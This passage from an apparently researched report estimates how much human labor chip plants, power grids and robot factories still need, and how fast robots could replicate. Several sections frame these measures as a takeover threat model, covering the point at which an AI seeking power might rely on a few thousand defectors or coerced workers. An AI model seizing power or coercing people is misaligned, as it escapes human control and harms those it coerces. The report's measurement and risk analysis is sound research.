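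The buying plans of State Grid, China's largest grid company, reflect this order of difficulty. Its 2026 plan covers 8,500 robots for about 6.8 billion yuan, according to Yicai. Of these, 5,000 are four-legged, 3,000 are two-armed inspection robots, and only 500, or 6 percent, are humanoids for live-line work. Buying several thousand more live-line robots in a later year would be a better sign of progress on repairs than another large order for four-legged robots.

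### Why the last few percent matter most

Suppose people must supply a fraction *f* of the total task hours *T*, and only *L* human hours are available. Then *f* × *T* can't exceed *L*, so *T* can't exceed *L*/*f*.

If 20 million people each work 2,000 hours a year, *L* is 40 billion hours. The last column of the table shows how many more years of growth each lower value of *f* allows than an *f* of 5 percent, if total work doubles every year.

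| Human share, *f* | Ceiling on total task hours a year | Added years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 billion | – |
| 1% | 4 trillion | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 40 trillion | 5.6 |
| 0 | None from human labor | No limit |

Cutting the human share from 5 to 1 percent raises the ceiling fivefold, but an industry that doubled every year would grow from the old ceiling to the new one in a little over two years. Only a share of zero removes the ceiling. If everyone died, *L* would be zero, and so would the ceiling for any *f* above zero. A stack that needs people for even 0.1 percent of its work therefore fails Cotra's test of adequacy.

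The real ceiling is probably lower than the formula gives, because workers can't all do each other's jobs. Suppose 10,000 technicians can repair a certain machine and together work 20 million hours a year. If those repairs make up 0.01 percent of all task hours, they limit total task hours to 200 billion a year, one-twentieth of the ceiling for a 1 percent human share. Training more technicians would raise the limit, but only as fast as people can learn the job.

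In the *Asterisk* debate, Lee predicted that companies would settle for this kind of arrangement, automating 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialized machines, hiring people for the rest, and then expanding the whole system. At 99 percent, a company could do 100 times as much work with the same number of employees. It would have little reason to spend heavily on automating the last 1 percent until it ran short of workers.

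Cotra expects otherwise. Earlier in the debate, she had said she thought general-purpose robots, trained on many kinds of work at once, would take over the varied tasks that remain, including ones nobody had planned for. When Lee made his prediction, she replied that she would watch whether automation of any kind was taking over more of the stack, but accepted that he might be right about the last tasks needing humanoids or something more exotic.

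The evidence from chip plants and grids fits Lee's prediction better so far. Specialized machines move the wafers, four-legged robots read the gauges, and people do the repairs. But Lee's prediction depends on the remaining tasks staying as awkward as they are now. SEMI wants equipment makers to build machines from standard modules with connections that robots can use. A robot could then swap a whole module instead of repairing it in place, so the human share of tasks could fall without humanoids or much better robot hands. Plants would first have to replace or adapt their older machines.

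GlobalFoundries plans to start trials of Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, in early 2027, initially to find out which tasks it can do. If humanoids are doing varied maintenance at several plants by 2030 without technicians guiding them, Lee's 1 percent will look much less secure. Lee himself has said that if companies could put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, automation might reach 100 percent after a decade or so.

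The number of people doing the last few percent of tasks also matters before it reaches zero. Cotra wants researchers to map how automated TSMC and power production are, and to track how many people the AI population needs. She argues that once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take power might get by with a small group of defectors or coerced workers. The percentage of tasks alone isn't enough to measure this, because 1 percent of a large enough industry is still millions of people.

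### The longest run with nobody on site

A sharper measure would be the longest time a site has kept working, and recovered from any faults, with nobody there. Timing would start when the last person left and stop when someone entered, took control remotely, or had to be called because output had fallen below a stated level, such as 90 percent of normal.

This measure reflects a rare but essential task that needs a person, even when machines do thousands of easier ones. Suppose a plant has many identical machines, each fails at random about once every 1,000 hours, and a run ends when a tenth of them have stopped. If only people can fix the machines, the run lasts about 105 hours, or a little over four days. If robots can fix 90 percent of the faults, it lasts 44 days, and if they can fix 99 percent, it lasts more than 14 months. But if the plant also needs a person to change its chemical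 drums every two weeks, either of those longer runs ends after two weeks.

A long run with no person present proves little if nothing went wrong, so the operator should also report how many faults occurred and how many the machines fixed themselves. For a grid, the run should include storms. It should also cover a whole region and end when a crew goes out, because many substations already go days without a visitor. By that standard, Hangzhou's run during the summer peak is less than a day.

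Companies could lengthen an unattended run by stocking up on supplies or finishing all their maintenance the day before. A 30-day run also can't test the replacement of a part that lasts three years. Any report of the result should list what was in storage at the start and which maintenance jobs came due. It should also list deliveries, since a truck driver who brings chemicals to the gate is still part of the process.

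A short run without staff doesn't prove that a site needs people, because owners may keep staff there for safety, insurance or legal reasons. Few owners would risk a modern chip plant just to set a record. An owner could start by running one group of machines over a weenkend with staff waiting outside, and deliberately introduce a few faults. If the machines passed, the owner could extend the test to a month and then to the whole building.

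## How much human labor remains in the whole supply chain behind AI?

A chip plant that ran for a month with nobody inside would still depend on the people who made its chemicals, spare parts and electricity. About half of each dollar spent on American computers and electronics goes to owners of capital along the supply chain, and most of the rest pays for human work. That split has been stable for years. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep the supply chain behind AI running, but nobody appears to have counted them.

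### Adding up suppliers' labor

Embodied labor is all the labor needed to produce one unit of final output, including direct labor and the labor of suppliers, their suppliers, and so on. Economists calculate it from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

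Suppose an economy has only two industries. A dollar of robots takes $0.20 of wages at the robot factory and $0.30 of chips. A dollar of chips takes $0.10 of wages at the chip plant and $0.10 of robots. The rest of each dollar goes to the factories' owners. If *r* is the embodied labor in a dollar of robots and *c* is the embodied labor in a dollar of chips, then:

*r* = 0.20 + 0.30*c*

*c* = 0.10 + 0.10*r*

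Substituting the second equation into the first gives *r* = 0.23 + 0.03*r*, so *r* is about 0.24 and *c* is about 0.12. Most of the robots' figure is the $0.20 paid at the robot factory. Chip workers add $0.03, and the people who built the chip plant's robots add $0.006. Each further step back along the chain adds less.

With hundreds of industries, economists solve all the equations at once:

λ = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹

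Here ℓ lists each industry's direct labor per dollar of output, and λ lists its embodied labor. Each column of the table A lists one industry's purchases from all the others, per dollar of its own output. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. An industry's embodied labor is its direct labor plus the embodied labor of everything it buys.

The last column of the table below shows what happens if the robot factory no longer needs any workers.

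| Product | Direct labor per dollar | Embodied labor per dollar | Embodied labor after robot assembly needs no workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | $0.20 | $0.24 | $0.03 |
| Chips | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.10 |

When the robot factory's direct labor falls to zero, a dollar of robots still embodies $0.03 of labor because people still make the chips. The labor embodied in chips falls by only a sixth. Since each industry buys from the other, neither product's embodied labor reaches zero until both industries stop using direct labor.

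This calculation also corrects for outsourcing, because a contractor's hours come back in through its customers' purchases.

### What the tables miss

The most detailed American tables cover 402 industries. The latest edition describes 2017, because the government surveys businesses every five years and then takes years to assemble the results. These categories are too broad to isolate a product like the photoresist that coats wafers, and the annual tables use even broader ones.

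Equipment is a bigger problem for chips. Standard tables cover things a business uses up, such as electricity and chemicals. They treat a machine that lasts for years as an investment and leave it out of A, so a calculation based only on these tables would omit the labor that went into a fab's chip-printing machines. Companion tables list the equipment each industry holds, but *Capital Flows in Global Value Chains* (Ding, 2021) reports that national accounts typically don't link the makers of capital goods to their users.

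The labor embodied in chipmaking machinery could be large. If making a dollar's worth of chips also wears out $0.25 of specialized machinery, and each dollar of machinery embodies $0.40 of labor, then counting this wear would raise the labor embodied in a dollar's worth of chips from $0.12 to about $0.23.

Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the tables, have used the same kind of inverse matrix to trace spending back to types of workers and capital. In *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*, Samuels and Senel (2026) found that workers without a college degree received an average of about 28 percent of American investment spending, which includes spending on new buildings and machinery. These workers received a smaller share of consumer spending, government spending and exports.

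The share for workers without degrees fell in every category between 1997 and 2023. This could be a sign that physical work is disappearing, since they do most of it. But more people now have degrees, so some of the decline may come from graduates taking jobs that non-graduates used to do.

### The network-adjusted capital share

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows a related measure, the network-adjusted private capital share. This is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting the whole supply chain. In the paper's two-industry example, the share is 76 percent for robots, with the other 24 percent going to wages, and 88 percent for chips.

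The lab interprets a share of 100 percent as a full self-replication loop, in which a product's supply chain needs no human labor. Phil Trammell, an economist who works on the tracker, told Epoch AI that such a product would still get made if everyone on Earth died.

No product is close to being made without human labor. In July 2026, the lab described the share for electronics as flat or slightly decreasing. The highest share in any sector was also flat, and below a peak from earlier in the millennium. In June, Trammell told the podcaster Patel that the share for American computers and electronic products was steady at around 50 percent. The share for semiconductors alone is also about half, but that figure is updated only when new tables appear every five years, so a sudden change in chipmaking could go unnoticed for years.

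Over the same period, capital's share of all American income has continued its long rise, which the lab grades as strong evidence of an economic transformation. Haver Analytics reports that labor's share fell from about 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, but it found no sign of an AI-driven decline in data through early 2026. The long-term trend is also disputed. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel about a study that found no fall in labor's share when it kept the accounting rules constant.

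Capital's share of the whole economy can rise even if no industry, including electronics, changes how it makes things. Suppose capital receives 70 percent of spending in one sector and 30 percent in another. If customers go from splitting their spending equally to putting 60 percent in the first sector, capital's overall share rises from 50 to 54 percent. The electronics figure is therefore more relevant to AI's dependence on labor than the economy-wide one, and it shows no progress toward a closed loop.

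### When the share moves but the work doesn't

The network-adjusted share measures how payments are split between workers and owners, which can change even if each product takes the same amount of human work. The table starts with a $100 computer whose supply chain pays $50 to workers and $50 to owners.

| Change | Wages | Owners' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $50 | 50% |
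| A shortage doubles the price | $50 | $150 | 75% |
| Pay rises 20 percent and the price stays the same | $60 | $40 | 40% |
| A supplier that pays $30 in wages and $10 to its owners moves abroad | $20 | $40 | 67% |

In the last row, foreign workers do the supplier's old job, but a calculation limited to domestic income leaves out their wages. Samuels and Senel's method has this limit because it counts imports as a single sum and doesn't trace the supply chains behind them. It also assumes that businesses earn no pure profit, so it counts any extra income from a shortage as a payment to capital. It counts taxes the same way, although the two economists plan to change this.

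Trammell's calculations use American data, and he has acknowledged that other countries may be further ahead in automation. This is a serious gap for AI hardware because Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and a fully automated fab there would barely affect the American figure.

Capital's share of income can also stay the same while labor almost disappears. If $50 of a product's price once went to workers and $50 to owners, and now $1 goes to each, capital's share is still 50 percent. Something like this happened in American chipmaking. Direct labor per unit of quality-adjusted output has almost disappeared since 1987, but Trammell says the split between capital and labor in semiconductors has more or less always been even.

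A reading of 100 percent might not prove that a loop is closed, either. Suppose a factory runs without workers but uses machines that people build by hand, and all its income goes to its owners and an equally automated power company. If the calculation leaves out the labor that built the machines, the factory's capital share is 100 percent, but the factory will stop when the machines wear out unless people build new ones. As of July, the lab had not published the working paper that will describe its full method.

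Measuring embodied hours, the human work done throughout the supply chain, would avoid the distortions from prices and pay. Ideally, statisticians would publish these hours by country and occupation, and include the work of building and replacing equipment. The breakdown by occupation would distinguish a technician repairing a pump from a lawyer reviewing a contract, which neither wages nor total hours can do.

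### How many people does AI need?

Cotra wants to track how many people are needed to sustain an AI population of millions. In her debate with Lee, she also asked how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs.

A rough calculation suggests that her guess of tens of millions of necessary workers is reasonable. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on building and running AI, and half of that went to workers earning an average of $25,000, it would support 20 million jobs. At an average of $50,000, it would support 10 million.

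The minimum headcount could be well below the number of jobs, because some employees work in sales or law, and others build new capacity that an AI population of constant size wouldn't need. It could also be higher, because workers need food, housing and medical care. If every two workers relied on one more person for these, 20 million workers would bring the total to 30 million people.

The minimum number of workers also depends on how long the AI has to keep running. Keeping today's data centers running for a week might take little more than power-plant operators and repair crews. Running them for ten years would also take chipmakers, miners and equipment builders, because processors wear out. Anyone publishing a headcount would need to state both the period and the size of the AI population it covers.

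Parts of the workforce are still growing. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* reports that industry leaders increasingly see skilled labor, like chips and power, as a limit on AI's expansion. Data centers need electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians, and the main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade. Total headcount could therefore rise for years even if each data center needed fewer people.

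### Why thousands would matter

An AI that seized power while it needed 20 million workers would have to keep most of them cooperating. If it needed only 5,000, the small group of defectors or coerced workers that Cotra worries about might be enough. A dictator or company that controlled the AI would have the same advantage.

The workers' skills matter as well as their number. If the 5,000 were the only people who could repair chip-printing machines, a few hundred of them could halt production by refusing to work, and an AI couldn't easily replace them. They would be easy to replace if they were carrying boxes under an AI's instructions, since almost anyone could do that. Cotra herself asked how much specialized expertise the necessary people would need. A fall in the number of experts would therefore be more worrying if AI had learned their jobs than if companies had given the same work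 to fewer people.

Lee doubts that the number of people AI depends on will fall to thousands while AI still needs people at all. He expects that AI would need tens of millions of people even if it made every decision and they only carried out its instructions. He doesn't claim to know the exact figure, but he argues that a modern economy makes many products from many inputs, so the small jobs left for people would add up.

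These jobs are also far apart, so they require many more people than the same hours of work would in one place. Suppose 100,000 sites each need one hour of human help a week. That is 5.2 million hours a year, or the work of 2,600 full-time employees, which is all that a measure of embodied labor would count. But if each site is too remote to share a worker, the stack needs 100,000 people. If help has to be available around the clock, each site needs at least four people working in shifts, for a total of at least 400,000.

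Teleoperated robots would reduce this remainder, and so would cheap travel when the work can wait. Lee's argument is therefore strongest for urgent repairs that robots on site can't do even when a person steers them.

Lee also pointed out that if AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. At that scale, the poor durability that makes humanoids uneconomic for ordinary businesses would hardly matter. If he is right, a human workforce in the low thousands might not last long, because even bad robots could replace the remaining people, except in work that needs better hands than the robots have or knowledge the AI lacks.

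Binder is less concerned about leftover tasks. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He expects that engineers will probably have automated that task by then. His argument assumes that the freed workers could move and retrain, which Lee's examples call into question.

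If Binder is right about the growth, the headcount could stay at 20 million while the AI population grew 20-fold. The number of people per AI system would fall by 95 percent, but an AI would still need the cooperation of 20 million people to keep the whole supply chain running. About a million could be enough if the AI population shrank back to its original size.

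## Can robots be made by robots without people?

Robots at FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, have assembled other robots since at least 2001. By one estimate, they have done so for up to 30 days at a time with nobody tending them. But no factory also makes all the chips, metals and machine tools that its robots need. The newest humanoid factories in China and the United States are less automated than FANUC's. Two estimates suggest that if machines could do all of this work without people, they could double in number about once a year.

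### Four meanings of "robots making robots"

News reports describe very different things as robots building robots. When Agility Robotics announced RoboFab, its factory in Oregon, OPB (2023) reported that the plant would "rely on Digit robots to build robots." Agility Robotics' *Opening RoboFab* (2023) describes Digit's job more narrowly, as moving, loading and unloading plastic storage bins.

| Step | What the machines do | What people still provide |
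|---|---|---|
| Robot helpers | Carry parts or tighten screws in a robot factory | The rest of the assembly, and everything listed below |
| Unattended assembly | Put whole robots together with nobody present | Parts, difficult repairs, changes to the product |
| Automated parts | Also make motors, gears, circuit boards and casings | Materials, chips, and the machines that make the parts |
| Self-supply | Also make the factory's own machines, materials and energy | Nothing |

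A company can take these steps out of order, for example by automating motor production while people still assemble the robots. Only self-supply would let a robot population keep growing without people.

### Closure

Closure is the share of what a production system needs that it makes itself. The idea addresses a gap in the work of John von Neumann, the mathematician who first studied machine reproduction seriously. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, so it did not have to make them. The machine follows a tape of instructions, picking up parts, throwing back the wrong ones and joining the right ones. It then gives the finished copy a duplicate of the tape and switches it on.

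Von Neumann's machine is given complicated parts and does not have to make them. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes an extreme case in which reproduction would be trivial because a robot would only have to insert a fuse into another robot to finish it.

The NASA team proposed a harder test, a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would use only local materials and grow until it could build copies of itself. It would have closure if it could supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needed. To reach closure, engineers would look for anything the factory couldn't make, add a way to make it, and check again, since each added machine needs parts of its own. *Self-replicating systems*, another 1980 NASA report, by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, also discussed closure and outlined a 20-year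 development program, but nobody has built such a factory.

*Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar factories, extends the concept of closure to energy and information. The NASA factory would not have achieved full information closure, because its designers expected people to control and reprogram it remotely.

A closure percentage depends on whether it measures kinds of part, weight or cost. Suppose a humanoid has 1,000 kinds of parts and an automated factory makes all of them except ten kinds of chip. Closure is 99 percent by kinds of part and probably higher by weight, but only about 85 to 90 percent by cost, based on McKinsey's estimate of computing's share of parts costs. If outside suppliers can provide chips for only a million robots a year, the factory can't make more than that, however many robots work there.

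### The factories and their staff

FANUC has gone furthest toward making robots without people. Machine Design's *Barely There* cites an estimate that its unattended plant makes 50 robots every 24 hours. At that rate, the plant would make about 18,000 a year, equal to 3 percent of the industrial robots that factories installed worldwide in 2025.

FANUC has also automated the production of some parts. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, its robots have made cabinets for robot controllers since 2000 by cutting, bending, welding and painting sheet metal. When the company renewed the original building in 2022, it added devices that clean the metal-shaping dies, which is a maintenance task. Its stated goal was for the building to run for long periods with "minimal staff," so it still expected to need some people.

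Some FANUC factories have only a handful of people at work, the head of its European business said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021). Most people in its plants are engineers, who get a phone alarm when something goes wrong. They also have to reprogram the robots whenever production changes, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*.

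FANUC's record is a reason not to read too much into unattended assembly. The company announced it about 25 years ago, and world installations of industrial robots still take almost seven years to double. An unattended humanoid line would be a useful achievement, but FANUC's experience suggests that it could run for decades while people kept supplying its chips and steel.

Agility designed its RoboFab plant to make more than 10,000 robots a year with more than 500 workers. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is about 100 hours of human labor per robot. Denain and Rivière put the plant's actual output at only 150 to 500 robots a year. They assume the building could support about 6,000, which would raise the labor per robot to about 167 hours. Agility doesn't appear to have published the plant's current headcount.

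1X has a factory in Hayward, California, with more than 200 staff and capacity for 10,000 NEO robots in the first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. At full capacity, that would be about 40 hours of staff time per robot, but the factory was still hiring. Automated lines there wind the copper coils for NEO's motors, according to The Robot Report. 1X emphasizes in *NEO Factory* that it makes parts instead of just assembling purchased ones, but that doesn't show how much of the work people do.

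China's newest large plant, UBTECH's in Liuzhou, opened on September 12, 2026. Its humanoids work alongside human staff, unstacking boxes and loading and carrying materials, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). The final assembly area has robot arms, driverless carts, rotating workbenches and lifting aids for heavy parts. UBTECH has not published a headcount.

Each UBTECH robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types, and an automated system manages their supply and tightening, according to *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026). If each screw takes five seconds, the plant needs about 17 screwdrivers running at once to meet its design rate of one robot every ten minutes. Screws suit machines well because the motion is always the same. Wiring is much harder to automate, and people still do almost all of it in car production.

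At one robot every ten minutes, a line would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, to make 10,000 robots. If it ran day and night, it could make over 50,000 a year. UBTECH's planned capacity of 10,000 therefore looks more like one staffed shift a day than unattended production, although weak demand could also explain it.

| Factory | Planned or estimated output | Staff | Human hours per robot | Steps reached |
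|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | 50 a day | A handful at some plants | – | Unattended assembly; some automated parts |
| RoboFab | 10,000 a year | Over 500 planned | About 100 | Robot helpers |
| 1X, Hayward | 10,000 in the first year | Over 200 | About 40 | Some automated parts |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | Over 10,000 a year | – | – | Robot helpers; some automated assembly |

The hours are for full output, which neither American plant is known to have reached. They also leave out most suppliers.

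### How quickly a robot population could double

Suppose robots can do every job in their own supply chain, and making one more robot takes 4,000 robot-hours, including mining, parts, assembly and a share of the work of building new factories. If each robot works 6,000 hours a year and spends half of them making more robots, it contributes 3,000 hours, or three-quarters of a new robot, per year.

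The stock therefore grows at a rate of 75 percent a year before wear. New robots start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.75, or about eleven months. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, an average life of five years, the growth rate falls to 55 percent and the doubling time rises to about fifteen months. In symbols:

*g* = *H* × *s* / *e* − *d*

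Here *g* is the growth rate, *H* is hours worked per robot per year, *s* is the share spent on replication, *e* is the robot-hours needed to make one robot, and *d* is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example with a five-year average life | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 15 months |
| Robots spend all their hours on replication | 6 months |
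| Each robot takes 8,000 robot-hours to make | 4 years |
| Work takes six months to result in a new robot | 20 months |
| Work takes two years to result in a new robot | 33 months |
| Robots last one year on average | Never; the population shrinks |

Durability matters a great deal here, as Lee argued it does for ordinary businesses, but so does the pattern of failures. If every robot lasted exactly five years, the doubling time would be little more than eleven months, because most robots in a fast-growing population would be young.

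The figure of 4,000 hours is an assumption, but a rough check suggests it is reasonable. If half the price of a $30,000 robot went to labor at $12.50 an hour, making the robot would take 1,200 hours of human work, or 2,400 hours of work by robots at half human speed. Building new mines, power plants and factories would add more hours.

Counting only RoboFab's 100 hours of assembly, instead of 4,000 hours, gives the absurd result that the same robots would double in number in about eight days. A claim that robots can quickly build copies of themselves is therefore meaningless without an account of where the parts come from.

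### Forethought's three stages

Forethought expects physical production to accelerate in three stages. In the first, AI directs human labor. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them as they work and reorganize whole factories. Forethought estimates that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people leaving office jobs for manual ones would double it again, for about a tenfold gain overall.

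That figure is probably too high for many industries. A chip plant whose machines already run day and night, for example, can't produce ten times as much just by giving its staff better advice. The stage still matters for tracking the physical-labor bottleneck, because the number of people doing physical work could rise shortly before AI replaces them.

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the remaining physical work, and a network of factories can reproduce itself, though no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast such a network could grow with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

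One way to estimate how fast factories could double is to compare what they produce each year with what they are worth. American manufacturers add value each year equal to roughly half the value of their buildings and equipment, so if all the added value went into new equipment, those assets would double in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI to cut that time to a year or less.

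The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did six times the work of a $40,000-a-year laborer would take five months. But today's robot prices cover only a small share of a factory's cost each year, while a fast-growing robot population would have to build new factories in full. After accounting for this and the extra cost of building quickly, Forethought estimates one to two years. It reduces this to about one year by removing the cost of human office work.

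Growth would then speed up as experience made robots cheaper to build. Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three population doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. These nine doublings would multiply the population by 512 in just over five years.

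The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build very small things. Forethought reasons that small objects are faster to make, and uses animals to estimate the speed limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but they are weak evidence about industry, because animals grow from food that other organisms have made and don't have to refine metal or build a chip plant.

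### A 2026 estimate of growth

Binder estimated in August that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its physical output roughly every year. The calculation uses input-output tables to find the fastest rate at which industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. It assumes no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers.

Binder's technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds one obstacle at a time, so each row of the table includes the obstacles above it. The table converts the account's growth rates into doubling times in months.

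| Assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Industry has to build robots and computers to replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

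The largest delay comes from consumption, which is a choice. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, partly because extra factories would have no workers.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 5 percent of output today to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 to 17 percent. Binder expects this shift to take several years, so yearly doubling would not begin as soon as AI could do every job.

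### Testing the assumptions

The two estimates agree partly because they have a common origin. Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest its method of comparing factories' output with their value, and both use American data on factories and equipment. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they were independent. Forethought also calls its work a rough research note, and in one place gives the initial doubling time as a few years instead of one year.

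Both estimates assume that machines can do every necessary task. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do this, even if people still did all the research. However, according to an introduction to a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), such calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. Binder largely concedes this, calling the prospect of full automation a question about technology, not economics.

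In a model of past growth by the economists Jones and Tonetti, the tasks that improve most slowly hold back total output. When the economists stopped machines in the model from taking over new tasks, productivity growth fell sharply, even though the machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Similarly, faster robots on FANUC's assembly line would not relieve a shortage of chips.

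Binder's assumption about the cost of robots is less of a weakness. Binder assumes a $30,000 humanoid that works as fast as a person, around the clock, all year. A robot that worked at a third of human speed for 4,000 hours a year would do less than a sixth as much. When Binder tested a case where both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants running around the clock rose from 11 to 18 months. Binder's essay calls this change insignificant, which understates it, but growth would still be extremely fast. Slow, expensive robots would delay an industrial explosion much less than robots that couldn't do some of the work at all.

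A shortage of one essential machine can also go unnoticed in the tables' broad categories. Binder's longest delays, two years for buildings and six months for equipment, give a doubling time of 18 months. But some specialized equipment already takes more than a year to arrive, and if chip-printing machines took several years to multiply, the rest of the economy might have to wait for them.

Humanoids may also be the wrong machines to count. *Toward deep automation* argues that mass production depends on simple devices that each make a single motion. If such a device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, it does 1,000 times as much work per dollar. On this view, the important step is for AI to design and build specialized machinery. A count of humanoids could miss this step, but Binder's method would capture it if the tables were up to date.

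### Three measures to watch

Human hours per robot should include all embodied labor, including the work of building the factories, because the hours spent running a factory can fall for ordinary reasons such as larger scale. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, or 8 to 24 hours per robot. Larger factories could therefore cut RoboFab's 100 hours by three-quarters or more while people still ran every plant.

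To measure closure by parts, a robot maker could publish a full list of parts, materials and production machines, and mark those that come from plants with no human labor. As with a chip plant's tasks, the unmarked items would be more informative than the percentage marked. Automating the production of chips or precision gears would remove a limit on the whole robot population, whereas automating the production of another casing would matter little.

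The time it takes to build a factory limits how soon robots can produce more robots. Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months in China when cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up factory buildings in three to six months. Human crews built Tesla's Shanghai car plant in 168 days, so a fast build is a sign of self-replication only if the human hours spent on construction also fall.

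## Could the need for human labor end suddenly?

Better software could improve the skills of existing robots within weeks, but building enough robots to replace AI's human workforce would take years. In one test, a robot arm worked five times faster when a person steered it than when its own software did, so software is limiting at least some existing robots. But even if every existing humanoid worked as fast as a person, together they would do the work of only about 100,000 people, and the AI production stack probably needs tens of millions.

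### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of robots physically able to do more than their current software allows. If a large one exists, a single advance in AI could make many robots more useful at once, without new factories. Lagging indicators, such as labor per tonne of ore, would give little warning, especially since statisticians publish them months or years after the period they cover.

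Cotra and Lee debated whether humanoids have "bad bodies" or "bad brains." Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem, as she believes they were for self-driving cars. Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he expected it to lack the bodies. So they disagree less about software than their forecasts suggest, and more about what today's machines could do with better software.

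### The teleoperation test

One way to test a robot's body separately from its brain is to have a skilled person steer the robot through a task, then have the robot try the same task alone. If the person succeeds, the body must be able to do the task. The difference between the two results, called the teleoperation gap, measures the overhang for that robot and task.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reports the most careful test of this kind. Four publicly available AI models, each trained on about 13 hours of demonstrations, took turns controlling a robot arm with a two-finger gripper to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The person supervising didn't know which model was in control. People also steered the same arm through 396 trials.

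PhAIL's launch announcement adds a third comparison, with people who did the task by hand.

| Who did the work | Items per hour | Share of human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% |
| A person steering the arm | 330 | 25% |
| The best AI model | 64 | 5% |

A person operating the robot arm works four times slower than by hand, and software operating the same arm is five times slower than that person. Arkhangelskiy's paper puts this second slowdown at about a factor of seven, using a measure that also penalizes items the robot never finished moving. The best model moved only about half the items before time ran out, and someone had to step in every four minutes.

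Software as good as a human operator would greatly reduce costs. The $30,000 robot in the earlier cost example costs $4.35 an hour before operators' pay. At 5 percent of human speed, it would cost about $90 to do what a person does in an hour. At 25 percent, it would cost about $17.50, which is within the range of American laborers' wages, though the robot would still take four times as long as a person.

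On easy tasks, the gap between human and AI control of a robot can nearly vanish. In *Teleopit* (2026), people steered a humanoid to put a bottle in a box and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two AI models trained on those recordings succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20. Such a task has little overhang left, at least in success rate.

### Why the test can understate what a body can do

A robot may do badly under human control because the controls are poor. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) reports that people took 7 seconds to pick up a pen by hand and 31 seconds to do it through a robot with the best control method tested. Scooping salt through the robot took 37 to 67 seconds on average, depending on the method. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), new controls let operators do three tasks, including installing a light bulb,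 that they couldn't do reliably with any of the older systems tested.

Operators also usually can't feel what the robot touches. *The Missing Touch* (2026) gave them a sense of where and how an object pressed on the robot's fingers as they rolled a peg. A model trained on recordings made with this feedback succeeded in 12 of 13 attempts, compared with 12 of 19 for one trained on recordings made without it. With so few attempts, luck could explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that some apparent limits of software come from poor training examples.

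A robot can perform better than it does under even a good human operator. In *SAPS* (2026), 13 people shared control of a real robot with an AI model, and together they succeeded more often than either the people or the model alone. An AI that read the robot's sensors directly, without a headset or a video delay, might do better still. The teleoperation gap is therefore a minimum estimate of the overhang in skill. It doesn't measure how long the robot's body would last under regular use.

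### Language models controlling robots

General-purpose language models are one possible source of a sudden improvement, because companies are already spending heavily to make them better at other tasks. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested twelve models from five companies on simulated robots and a real four-legged one. The models could set the motors' forces directly, write a control program, train a new controller, or give instructions to an already trained controller.

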